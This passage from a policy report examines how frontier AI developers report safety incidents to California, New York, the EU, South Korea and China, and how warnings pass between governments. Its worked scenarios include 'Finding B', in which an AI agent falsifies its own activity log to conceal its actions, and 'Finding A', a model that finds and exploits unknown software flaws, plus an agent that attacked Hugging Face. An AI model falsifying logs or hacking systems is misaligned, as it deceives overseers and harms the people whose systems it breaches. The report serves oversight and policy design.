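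Neither state requires a developer to send a correction, but New York could change this without a new statute. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which contains the amended RAISE Act, lets the new office consider further reporting requirements, including for information after a critical safety incident. The office could use that power to require a correction, a common number or a list of the other authorities the developer has told.

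No body now does for AI reports what ICH does for drug reports. Agarwal and Nene found in *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (2025) that most jurisdictions lacked standard categories and procedures for AI incidents. They give standards organisations the job of writing these. One such organisation, the International Organization for Standardization, published the technical standard that the current E2B is based on. A standards organisation could write a format for AI reports without a treaty, but each government would still have to adopt it.

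### Accepting a federal report

California and New York have already written one form of coordination into their laws. Each state may accept compliance with a federal reporting standard in place of its own incident report. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) calls New York's version "federal reciprocity". The steps are nearly the same in both states:

1. The state office adopts a regulation that designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document. The document's reporting standard must be substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.
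2. A developer declares to the state that it will follow the federal standard.
3. The state treats the developer as complying with its own incident rules for as long as the developer meets the federal ones. A breach of the federal standard becomes a violation of state law.
4. The state must revoke the designation if the federal standard no longer qualifies.

Congress would not have to pass a law, because a guidance document can qualify. A federal agency could publish voluntary guidance, and the states could make it enforceable against developers that chose to follow it. No suitable federal standard existed in May 2026.

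California and New York might not accept the same federal standard. A ten-day federal deadline would be stricter than California's 15 days but much looser than New York's 72 hours. A developer could then end up using the federal form for California and the state form for New York.

New York will still receive a copy of each report that a developer sends to Washington. California's law, as AGORA reproduces it, does not require this copy, so if Cal OES accepted a federal standard, it could stop receiving incident reports unless federal officials or the company chose to send them. The 2022 cyber law avoids this problem by requiring a working way to share reports first.

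The federal route would not help with reports to the EU or South Korea, because neither US state can designate a foreign standard. It would not replace the internal-use summaries either, because under both states' laws a federal standard cannot satisfy the duty to send them. So for Finding A, large developers would still write to each state separately.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written for Governor Newsom in 2025, encouraged this combination of state rules and convergence, arguing that states can try new policies while working towards harmonisation, which it called critical to reducing the burden on developers (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). Whether officials also learn more depends on details such as New York's copy.

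### What one company can do alone

A developer can make its own reports consistent without the agreement of any of these governments. Drug companies again provide a model. EU law requires each company to name one qualified person responsible for drug safety. Companies also keep a core document on each medicine's risks and compare it with the wording each country approves.

For Finding B, in which an agent falsified its own activity log, an AI company could proceed as follows:

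1. On Monday 1 March 2027, when an engineer notices the altered log, the company opens one record and gives the case a number. Staff enter each fact with the time they learned it and mark it as known, estimated or unknown.
2. One named person, with a deputy for weekends, decides whether the facts support a reasonable belief that a reportable incident has occurred. Lawyers and engineers advise, but they do not make separate decisions for separate countries.
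3. On 4 March, New York's deadline, the company sends the same core facts to DFS, Cal OES, the AI Office and MSIT. Every copy lists all four recipients.
4. On 12 March, the day after the investigation ends, the company sends all four the same correction: the model concealed its actions, and the logging software worked properly.
5. The company logs every difference between the versions, with a reason.

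New York's law will require a large developer to name three contacts for questions from DFS "or other governmental entities", and the first of them would be a natural choice to make the decision in step 2. Davis Polk advises companies to reuse their California procedures for New York. That makes sense for the content of a report, but a procedure built around California's 15-day deadline would miss New York's 72-hour limit.

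The log of differences might look like this:

| Item | Core record | Version sent | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 26 February to 1 March | California: 26 February | The form takes one date |
| Type of behaviour | The agent falsified its log | EU: no use of the word "deception" | The Code's definition requires systematic behaviour |
| Cause | Unknown on 4 March | All four: corrected on 12 March | The investigation ended |
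| Stored password | The company holds the full details | All four: password omitted | Disclosure could allow another break-in |

If an official later asks why two reports differ, the company can answer from the log it kept at the time. Its staff could also use the log to spot differences that had no good reason.

One drawback of sending all the reports at once is that on 4 March the company would be telling three governments about an event that it might not yet have to report and that might turn out to be a software fault. If the event proves not to be a critical safety incident, the two states' public-records exemptions might not protect a voluntary report on it. A cautious company could first send the other three offices a short notice with the case number and a list of recipients, and hold back the details until it had checked each country's confidentiality rules.

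The reports could agree and still be inaccurate. If the record wrongly listed the logging software as the cause, the reports to all four offices would contain the same mistake, and officials could not find it by comparing them. The company therefore has to keep the original logs and server backups so that an investigator can check the record against them.

### Weak standards and attractive targets

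A common form may include only the items that the least demanding government requires. For AI, that could mean the four items on the California and New York forms. FIRE guards against this by marking 48 items as essential to full alignment. It also tells authorities that want full alignment not to add items of their own, so a government with an unusual concern would have to choose between full alignment and asking about that concern.

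New York has already lowered one AI standard by narrowing its definition of an incident to match California's. But it kept a much shorter reporting deadline than California's, so aligning one part of a law with another state's need not weaken the rest.

A form standardized early could also become outdated. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a technology-based classification written before the transformer, the design behind current language models, would now put most incidents under "other". Frequent revision avoids this but makes old and new reports harder to compare. A form with a short core and replaceable annexes would limit how much has to change.

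The objection to a single platform is about security. In October 2023, while the EU was negotiating the Cyber Resilience Act, dozens of security experts warned in an open letter that a government-held collection of unfixed software flaws would tempt spies and criminals. Regulators' systems have been hacked before. In 2020 attackers stole documents on a Covid-19 vaccine from the European Medicines Agency. In January 2024 intruders entered a US government system where chemical plants had filed assessments of their security weaknesses.

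The final text of the Cyber Resilience Act partly addresses the objection, because it lets the national team delay passing on a sensitive report in exceptional cases. The delay limits how many computers hold the dangerous details, but other governments have to wait longer for the report.

An AI platform would hold even more sensitive material if companies uploaded the full evidence for Finding A, which could include working attacks on flaws that nobody had repaired. The platform could instead hold a shared index listing only the case number, the company, the offices notified and a person to call at each. An official in Seoul could then see that an office in Brussels had the same case and call its contact there, while the attack code stayed on the developer's own servers. A thief who got into the index would still learn which companies had something to report.

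## Do companies become warning channels between states?

AI developers have warned several governments about their own models, but no government can yet count on such a warning. A company would be a warning channel between states if it met three conditions:

- Governments regularly learn of dangers that cross borders from the company first, rather than from a victim, a journalist or another government.
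- They can rely on what the company says.
- They act on it.

Microsoft came close to acting as a warning channel between states in 2022. On 23 February, hours before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, its analysts detected new data-destroying malware on Ukrainian networks. The company alerted the Ukrainian government and within about three hours had updated its antivirus software to block it. A White House official then asked Microsoft to share the details with Poland, the Baltic states and other European countries, according to *The New York Times*.

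Microsoft had little reason to distort that warning, because someone else had written the malware. But an AI developer that reports Finding A, a successful hacking test, is describing a danger in a product it hopes to sell.

### What companies can do that governments can't

A developer usually has the evidence before any government does, because it runs the tests, keeps the logs and knows which model an agent was using. In July 2026 Hugging Face could tell that an AI agent had attacked it, but needed OpenAI to establish whose agent it was.

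Large developers also have lawyers, sales staff and policy teams in many countries. Some laws, such as Korea's rule on domestic representatives, add to these contacts. A company can send one warning to Brussels, Sacramento and Seoul on the same afternoon, while officials in those places would first have to check whether they may share it with each other.

Companies can sometimes pass on a warning when governments can't. An intelligence agency may keep quiet about a danger to protect the source that revealed it, but a developer that finds the danger in its own tests has no source to protect. A company can also telephone a ministry in Taiwan, with which most governments have no formal diplomatic relations.

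A company can also accuse a foreign state more easily than a government can. In November 2025 Anthropic said that a group sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations around the world. The same statement from a government would have been a diplomatic act, and officials might have spent weeks clearing it with their own agencies and allies.

### Why governments may not be able to rely on them

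The company that has the evidence also decides who hears about it. Schwab and colleagues call this "detection asymmetry", a term from Gomez and colleagues. Developers can see safety problems that others can't, and they can decide whether to escalate them. The results can be unequal, as in the Mythos case, where US and British officials knew about the model's abilities months before the EU's cybersecurity agency could test a version of it.

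Companies have several reasons to tell governments too little. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2024), a proposal for a US warning system, draws on interviews with 66 experts. It found that developers feared that sharing test results with officials could leak trade secrets and damage their reputations. They also risked breaking the law, because proving that a model can design an illegal substance might mean making the substance. And if an outside tester thought a finding was serious and the company disagreed, nobody had a clear role in settling the disagreement.

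Companies can also have reasons to say too much. A frightening test result advertises a powerful model and may help persuade legislators to adopt rules that smaller competitors can't afford. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse. It released the model nine months later and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. The original caution may have been reasonable, but officials outside the company had little way to check. Security researchers complained that Anthropic's accusation in 2025 was also hard to check, because the report lacked technical details that defenders could look for on their own systems.

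A company cannot commit a state to anything either. O'Brien and colleagues write that one useful response to a dangerous capability is a credible signal that the US government does not intend to use it as a weapon. Only the US government can send that signal. If Anthropic told the South Korean government that a new model could break into power grids, Korean officials would want to know what the US government planned to do with it, and Anthropic could not answer on that government's behalf.

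The home government can also stop the company from warning other states. US export controls cut off foreign access to Anthropic's models in June 2026, and secrecy law limits what a developer may send abroad. Officials may not need a formal order, since the company depends on them for contracts and licences.

Governments may also want to control the information for strategic reasons. In May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he doubted that China would be discussing AI with the United States if China were ahead, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. A government that sees its technical lead as a source of influence has a reason to decide for itself which other countries hear about its companies' models.

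### Who hears first, and who acts

The 2026 record on the first condition is mixed even for the EU, the government with the most confirmed notices. Outside researchers exposed two of the five known break-ins, and the Commission learned of some incidents from the press.

Officials also give different accounts of the case in which OpenAI apparently reported fastest. Brando Benifei, who leads on AI in the European Parliament, said of the Hugging Face attack that "we learned of it from a corporate blog", according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. A Commission official said OpenAI informed the Commission before the incident became public. Both may be right, because the Commission could have known without telling Parliament. A confidential notice to one office doesn't warn everyone who might need to act, even within the same political system.

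Acting on a warning takes people and legal powers. The Next Web reported that the AI Office unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 employees when the office gained its enforcement powers in August 2026. In May, five members of the European Parliament had written to the Commission, saying that the office's resources did not match its expected tasks. Other countries have less capacity to act. Schwab and colleagues identified 31 bodies created specifically for AI in the twenty jurisdictions they studied. Only four had enforcement powers, and one of those had only been proposed, in a Kenyan bill. Almost none of the bodies that evaluate models could act on what they found.

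The clearest example of practical action comes from the United States, Anthropic's home country. By May, a month after the company announced Mythos Preview, the US Treasury was working with the 11 largest American banks to make sure they repaired software flaws, and it planned to do the same with smaller banks. The Daily Signal also quotes Bessent as saying that the government was consulting Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Foreign regulators have mostly responded to companies' warnings by asking questions, as the AI Office did after the break-ins, which is a form of action but doesn't repair banks' software.

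### Countries that nobody has to tell

The EU, Korean and US state laws give authorities in 29 of the United Nations' 193 member states some claim to a report, counting the United States because of the laws in California and New York. The other states fall into two overlapping groups.

Some countries have no reporting law that applies to the developer, even though its products are sold there. Canada, for instance, has a body that can evaluate models but does not require companies to tell it about incidents. India covers some AI incidents under its cyberattack rules, which require a report within six hours. Schwab and colleagues point out that rules reused in this way still apply only to the kinds of events they were written for. An AI failure that causes no data breach or outage may not have to be reported, however serious it is.

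OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China, Russia or Iran, so they have no customers there and probably few official contacts. US sanctions can also restrict some dealings. But a hospital in Tehran may run the same operating system as one in Toronto, so a flaw a model finds in it could endanger both.

These countries depend on another government or a public announcement for warnings. An announcement reaches all of them at once, but it also reaches attackers. The usual solution is to tell a small group first, so that its members can repair the flaws before anyone else hears. O'Brien and colleagues design their scheme this way to give defenders as much time as possible, but a country outside the group gets none of that time.

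Small countries may also struggle to recognise a wider pattern. If the same model fails in banks in Peru, Nigeria and Switzerland, each country sees only one failure. Schwab and colleagues found no body in any of the twenty jurisdictions whose job was to combine reports across providers and models. Citing Malonza (2026), they add that the places least equipped to spot such patterns also find a failure hardest to absorb.

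A possible alternative appeared in July 2026, when 29 countries joined a new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai. The Next Web says the organization's plans include few specifics, so it is too early to say whether it would warn its members.

### Chinese developers in Europe

Under the EU AI Act, Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot must send the AI Office the same reports as OpenAI does if they place a model with systemic risk on the EU market.

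However, the computing threshold may leave out some capable Chinese models. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, released in December 2024, used 37 billion parameters for each token, or fragment of text, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By a standard estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold. Unless the Commission designates such a model, its developer has no duty to report serious incidents.

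Newer models may exceed the threshold. The Next Web reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3, unveiled in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion total parameters and that developers ranked it above GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 on a blind coding leaderboard. The parameter count alone doesn't show how much computing the training took, because many large models use only a fraction of their parameters at once.

Kimi K3 is also an open-weight model, so anyone can download and run it. If a copy on a German company's server caused a serious incident, Moonshot might never find out. The AI Act exempts developers of some open-source models from other duties, but those whose models pose systemic risk must still report serious incidents.

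A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU, which keeps the technical documentation and cooperates with the AI Office. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking its obligations, it must resign and immediately tell the AI Office why. This gives the EU an unusual source of warning about a foreign developer, but only if the developer has appointed a representative and told it enough to recognise a breach.

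Chinese companies have not always accepted European authority. In January 2025, DeepSeek told Italy's data protection authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The regulator rejected this answer and ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data. In August 2025, no Chinese developer was on the Commission's list of signatories to the Code of Practice.

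Even a cooperative Chinese developer would face a conflict of laws. Article 36 of China's 2021 Data Security Law forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without the Chinese authorities' approval. The law does not define "law enforcement body". The AI Office can demand information and impose fines, so a careful company would probably assume that it is one.

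Suppose that in March 2027 a developer in Hangzhou discovers that its model has caused a serious incident in France. The EU's AI Act requires a report "without undue delay", but the evidence is on servers in Hangzhou, and Article 36 of China's Data Security Law sets no deadline for the Chinese authorities to decide whether the company may share it. If the company asks for approval, the Chinese authorities learn of the incident first and can decide what EU regulators may read. If it reports without approval, it risks a fine of up to 5 million yuan (roughly €600,000) in serious cases, and the authorities can also suspend its business or revoke its licence. The EU's maximum fine is much higher, at least €15 million, but a company based in Hangzhou may fear losing its licence more.

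European judges are unlikely to accept Chinese law as an excuse for withholding information. In 2024 the European Commission demanded emails that Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, kept on servers in China. Nuctech argued that handing them over could break Chinese law, but the president of the EU's General Court refused to suspend the demand.

A company could reduce the conflict by storing its European customers' logs in Europe, since Article 36 covers only data stored in China. That would help with an incident at a customer in Paris, but not with Finding A or Finding B, where the evidence comes from the developer's own tests or internal use.

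Some Chinese developers have at least taken part in discussions of shared reporting. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Tencent and MiniMax all had contributors to the World Internet Conference report of November 2026, which calls for coordinated incident reporting across platforms and regions. The report states that it does not represent any institution's position, so it does not commit any of these companies to warning a foreign government.

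### A warning is also intelligence

A report that helps one government protect its networks can help another attack them. China's treatment of ordinary software flaws shows why states worry about who learns of a danger first.

Since September 2021, companies that provide software or network equipment in China have had to report flaws in their products, including unrepaired ones, to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning of them. The rule also bars companies and researchers from sharing details of unpublished flaws with anyone abroad except the product's maker. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires companies to report only those flaws that attackers are already using.

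On 24 November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free tool that a vast number of programs use to record their activity, and reported it to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains the tool. Security researchers normally report a flaw to whoever maintains the software. The Chinese ministry said it heard about the flaw on 9 December, from another organisation. The ministry then suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months as a partner in its platform for sharing information about cyber threats.

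It is debatable whether the 48-hour rule applied, because Alibaba used Log4j in its products but had not made it. The rule only encourages people to report flaws in other companies' software. But the penalty showed Chinese companies that the ministry expected early reports. If Alibaba had reported the flaw to the ministry within 48 hours, the ministry would have known by 26 November, 13 days before the flaw became public.

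The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that investigated Log4j, worried that the Chinese rule gave Beijing time to exploit flaws before defenders could repair them. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rule had probably contributed to Chinese hackers' growing use of unknown flaws, but it inferred this from timing and did not prove it. Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso strengthened the case in a 2023 study for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, by tracing how the ministry's system passed flaw reports to a body under China's civilian intelligence service.

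Finding A would raise the same fear on a much larger scale, because a model that can find unknown flaws without help could find hundreds. If a Chinese developer's model found one in a European hospital's software, the rule would apparently let the developer tell the software's maker but not the AI Office. If an American developer sent the Chinese government its full test results, US officials would fear that it had given China a set of weapons.

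A company can lower this risk by reporting what the model can do without listing the flaws it found. A rival government would still learn from the report that the capability is achievable, and perhaps roughly how. O'Brien and colleagues argue that defenders can get ahead of a dangerous capability only if hostile actors don't yet know about it or can't yet obtain a model that has it. Each additional government a company warns makes it harder to keep hostile actors from learning about the capability.

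### Four arrangements for passing warnings on

Existing proposals and agreements assign companies different roles. Most of them put the home government, or no government, in charge of telling other countries.

| Arrangement | Who tells whom | Route to other governments | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated disclosure scheme (2024) | Developers and testers tell a US coordinator | The US government decides | Proposal |
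| Seoul commitments (2024) | Companies tell "trusted actors", including home governments | None specified | Voluntary |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement (2025) | Member companies tell one another | None required | Agreement among companies |
| US–China incident channel (2026) | Each government tells the other | Built in, for two countries | Agreed, with few public details |

O'Brien and colleagues propose that anyone who finds a dangerous capability report it to a coordinator inside the US government. The coordinator would sort the reports by seriousness and pass the important ones to agencies that can respond. A report about hacking would go to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, for example.

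The US government could then pass the information to other countries the danger might affect. It might do so through an arrangement with a single country, through the Five Eyes intelligence partnership with Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, or through the Australia Group, in which governments coordinate controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons. South Korea and the EU belong to the Australia Group but not to Five Eyes.

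The proposal includes a hypothetical case close to Finding A. A model becomes much better at attacking critical infrastructure in the United States and other nations. The agencies use it to find and repair flaws, and a year later an adversary with a similar model achieves little against American targets. The case does not mention repairs in the other nations. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately focus on the United States, where most leading developers are based, but their example shows how a scheme can protect the home country and leave others exposed.

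The Seoul commitments, which 16 companies made at an international summit in May 2024, also favour home governments. The companies promised to publish how they manage severe risks and to share more sensitive details with trusted actors, "including their respective home governments", as appropriate. The home government is the US government for OpenAI and the Chinese government for Zhipu AI, which also signed. The commitments don't stop a company from telling other governments, but they don't require it to, and neither the US nor China has to pass anything on.

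The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In March 2025 it announced that its members, which by then included Amazon and Meta, had agreed to share information about flaws, threats and worrying capabilities in their most advanced models. The agreement removed some of the obstacles O'Brien and colleagues had identified a year earlier, when companies feared that sharing test results might expose their secrets or break competition law.

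The agreement could help a company check whether its own model has a danger a competitor has discovered. It might also give the Forum the combined picture that public authorities lack. But all the members were American companies when they signed, and no government is a party. Several developers could therefore know about a danger before any state does.

The US–China channel limits companies' role the most. At a Washington summit in September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a communication channel for incidents involving "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

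Bessent said in November that either government would be able to warn the other quickly about a serious incident involving its own models. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted on 13 November that he did not say whether the channel was working yet. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), the governments also had not said publicly who would staff it, which incidents would qualify or what should happen after an alert. The article cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

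The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. That agreement covers the use of AI in war but not how the two countries would tell each other about an accident at an AI developer.

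Several proposals would fill in the missing details. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* recommends shared definitions of incidents, routine exchanges, notification procedures and a joint review after each incident. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* would place the channel in civilian agencies because political crises tend to disrupt military contacts. It would also exclude attacks that clearly come from a state, but an alert might arrive before anyone knew who was responsible, so officials could not always tell whether an incident was a state attack.

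Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that leaders' support produces "a channel rather than a process" without agencies able to evaluate models, set thresholds and follow up. The US side has a further weakness because its warnings would have to start with a company. Before Washington could tell Beijing about an incident at OpenAI, it would have to hear about it from OpenAI, California or a victim. A 2023 executive order made developers report some safety test results to the Commerce Department, but Trump revoked it in January 2025, and no general federal reporting duty has replaced it.
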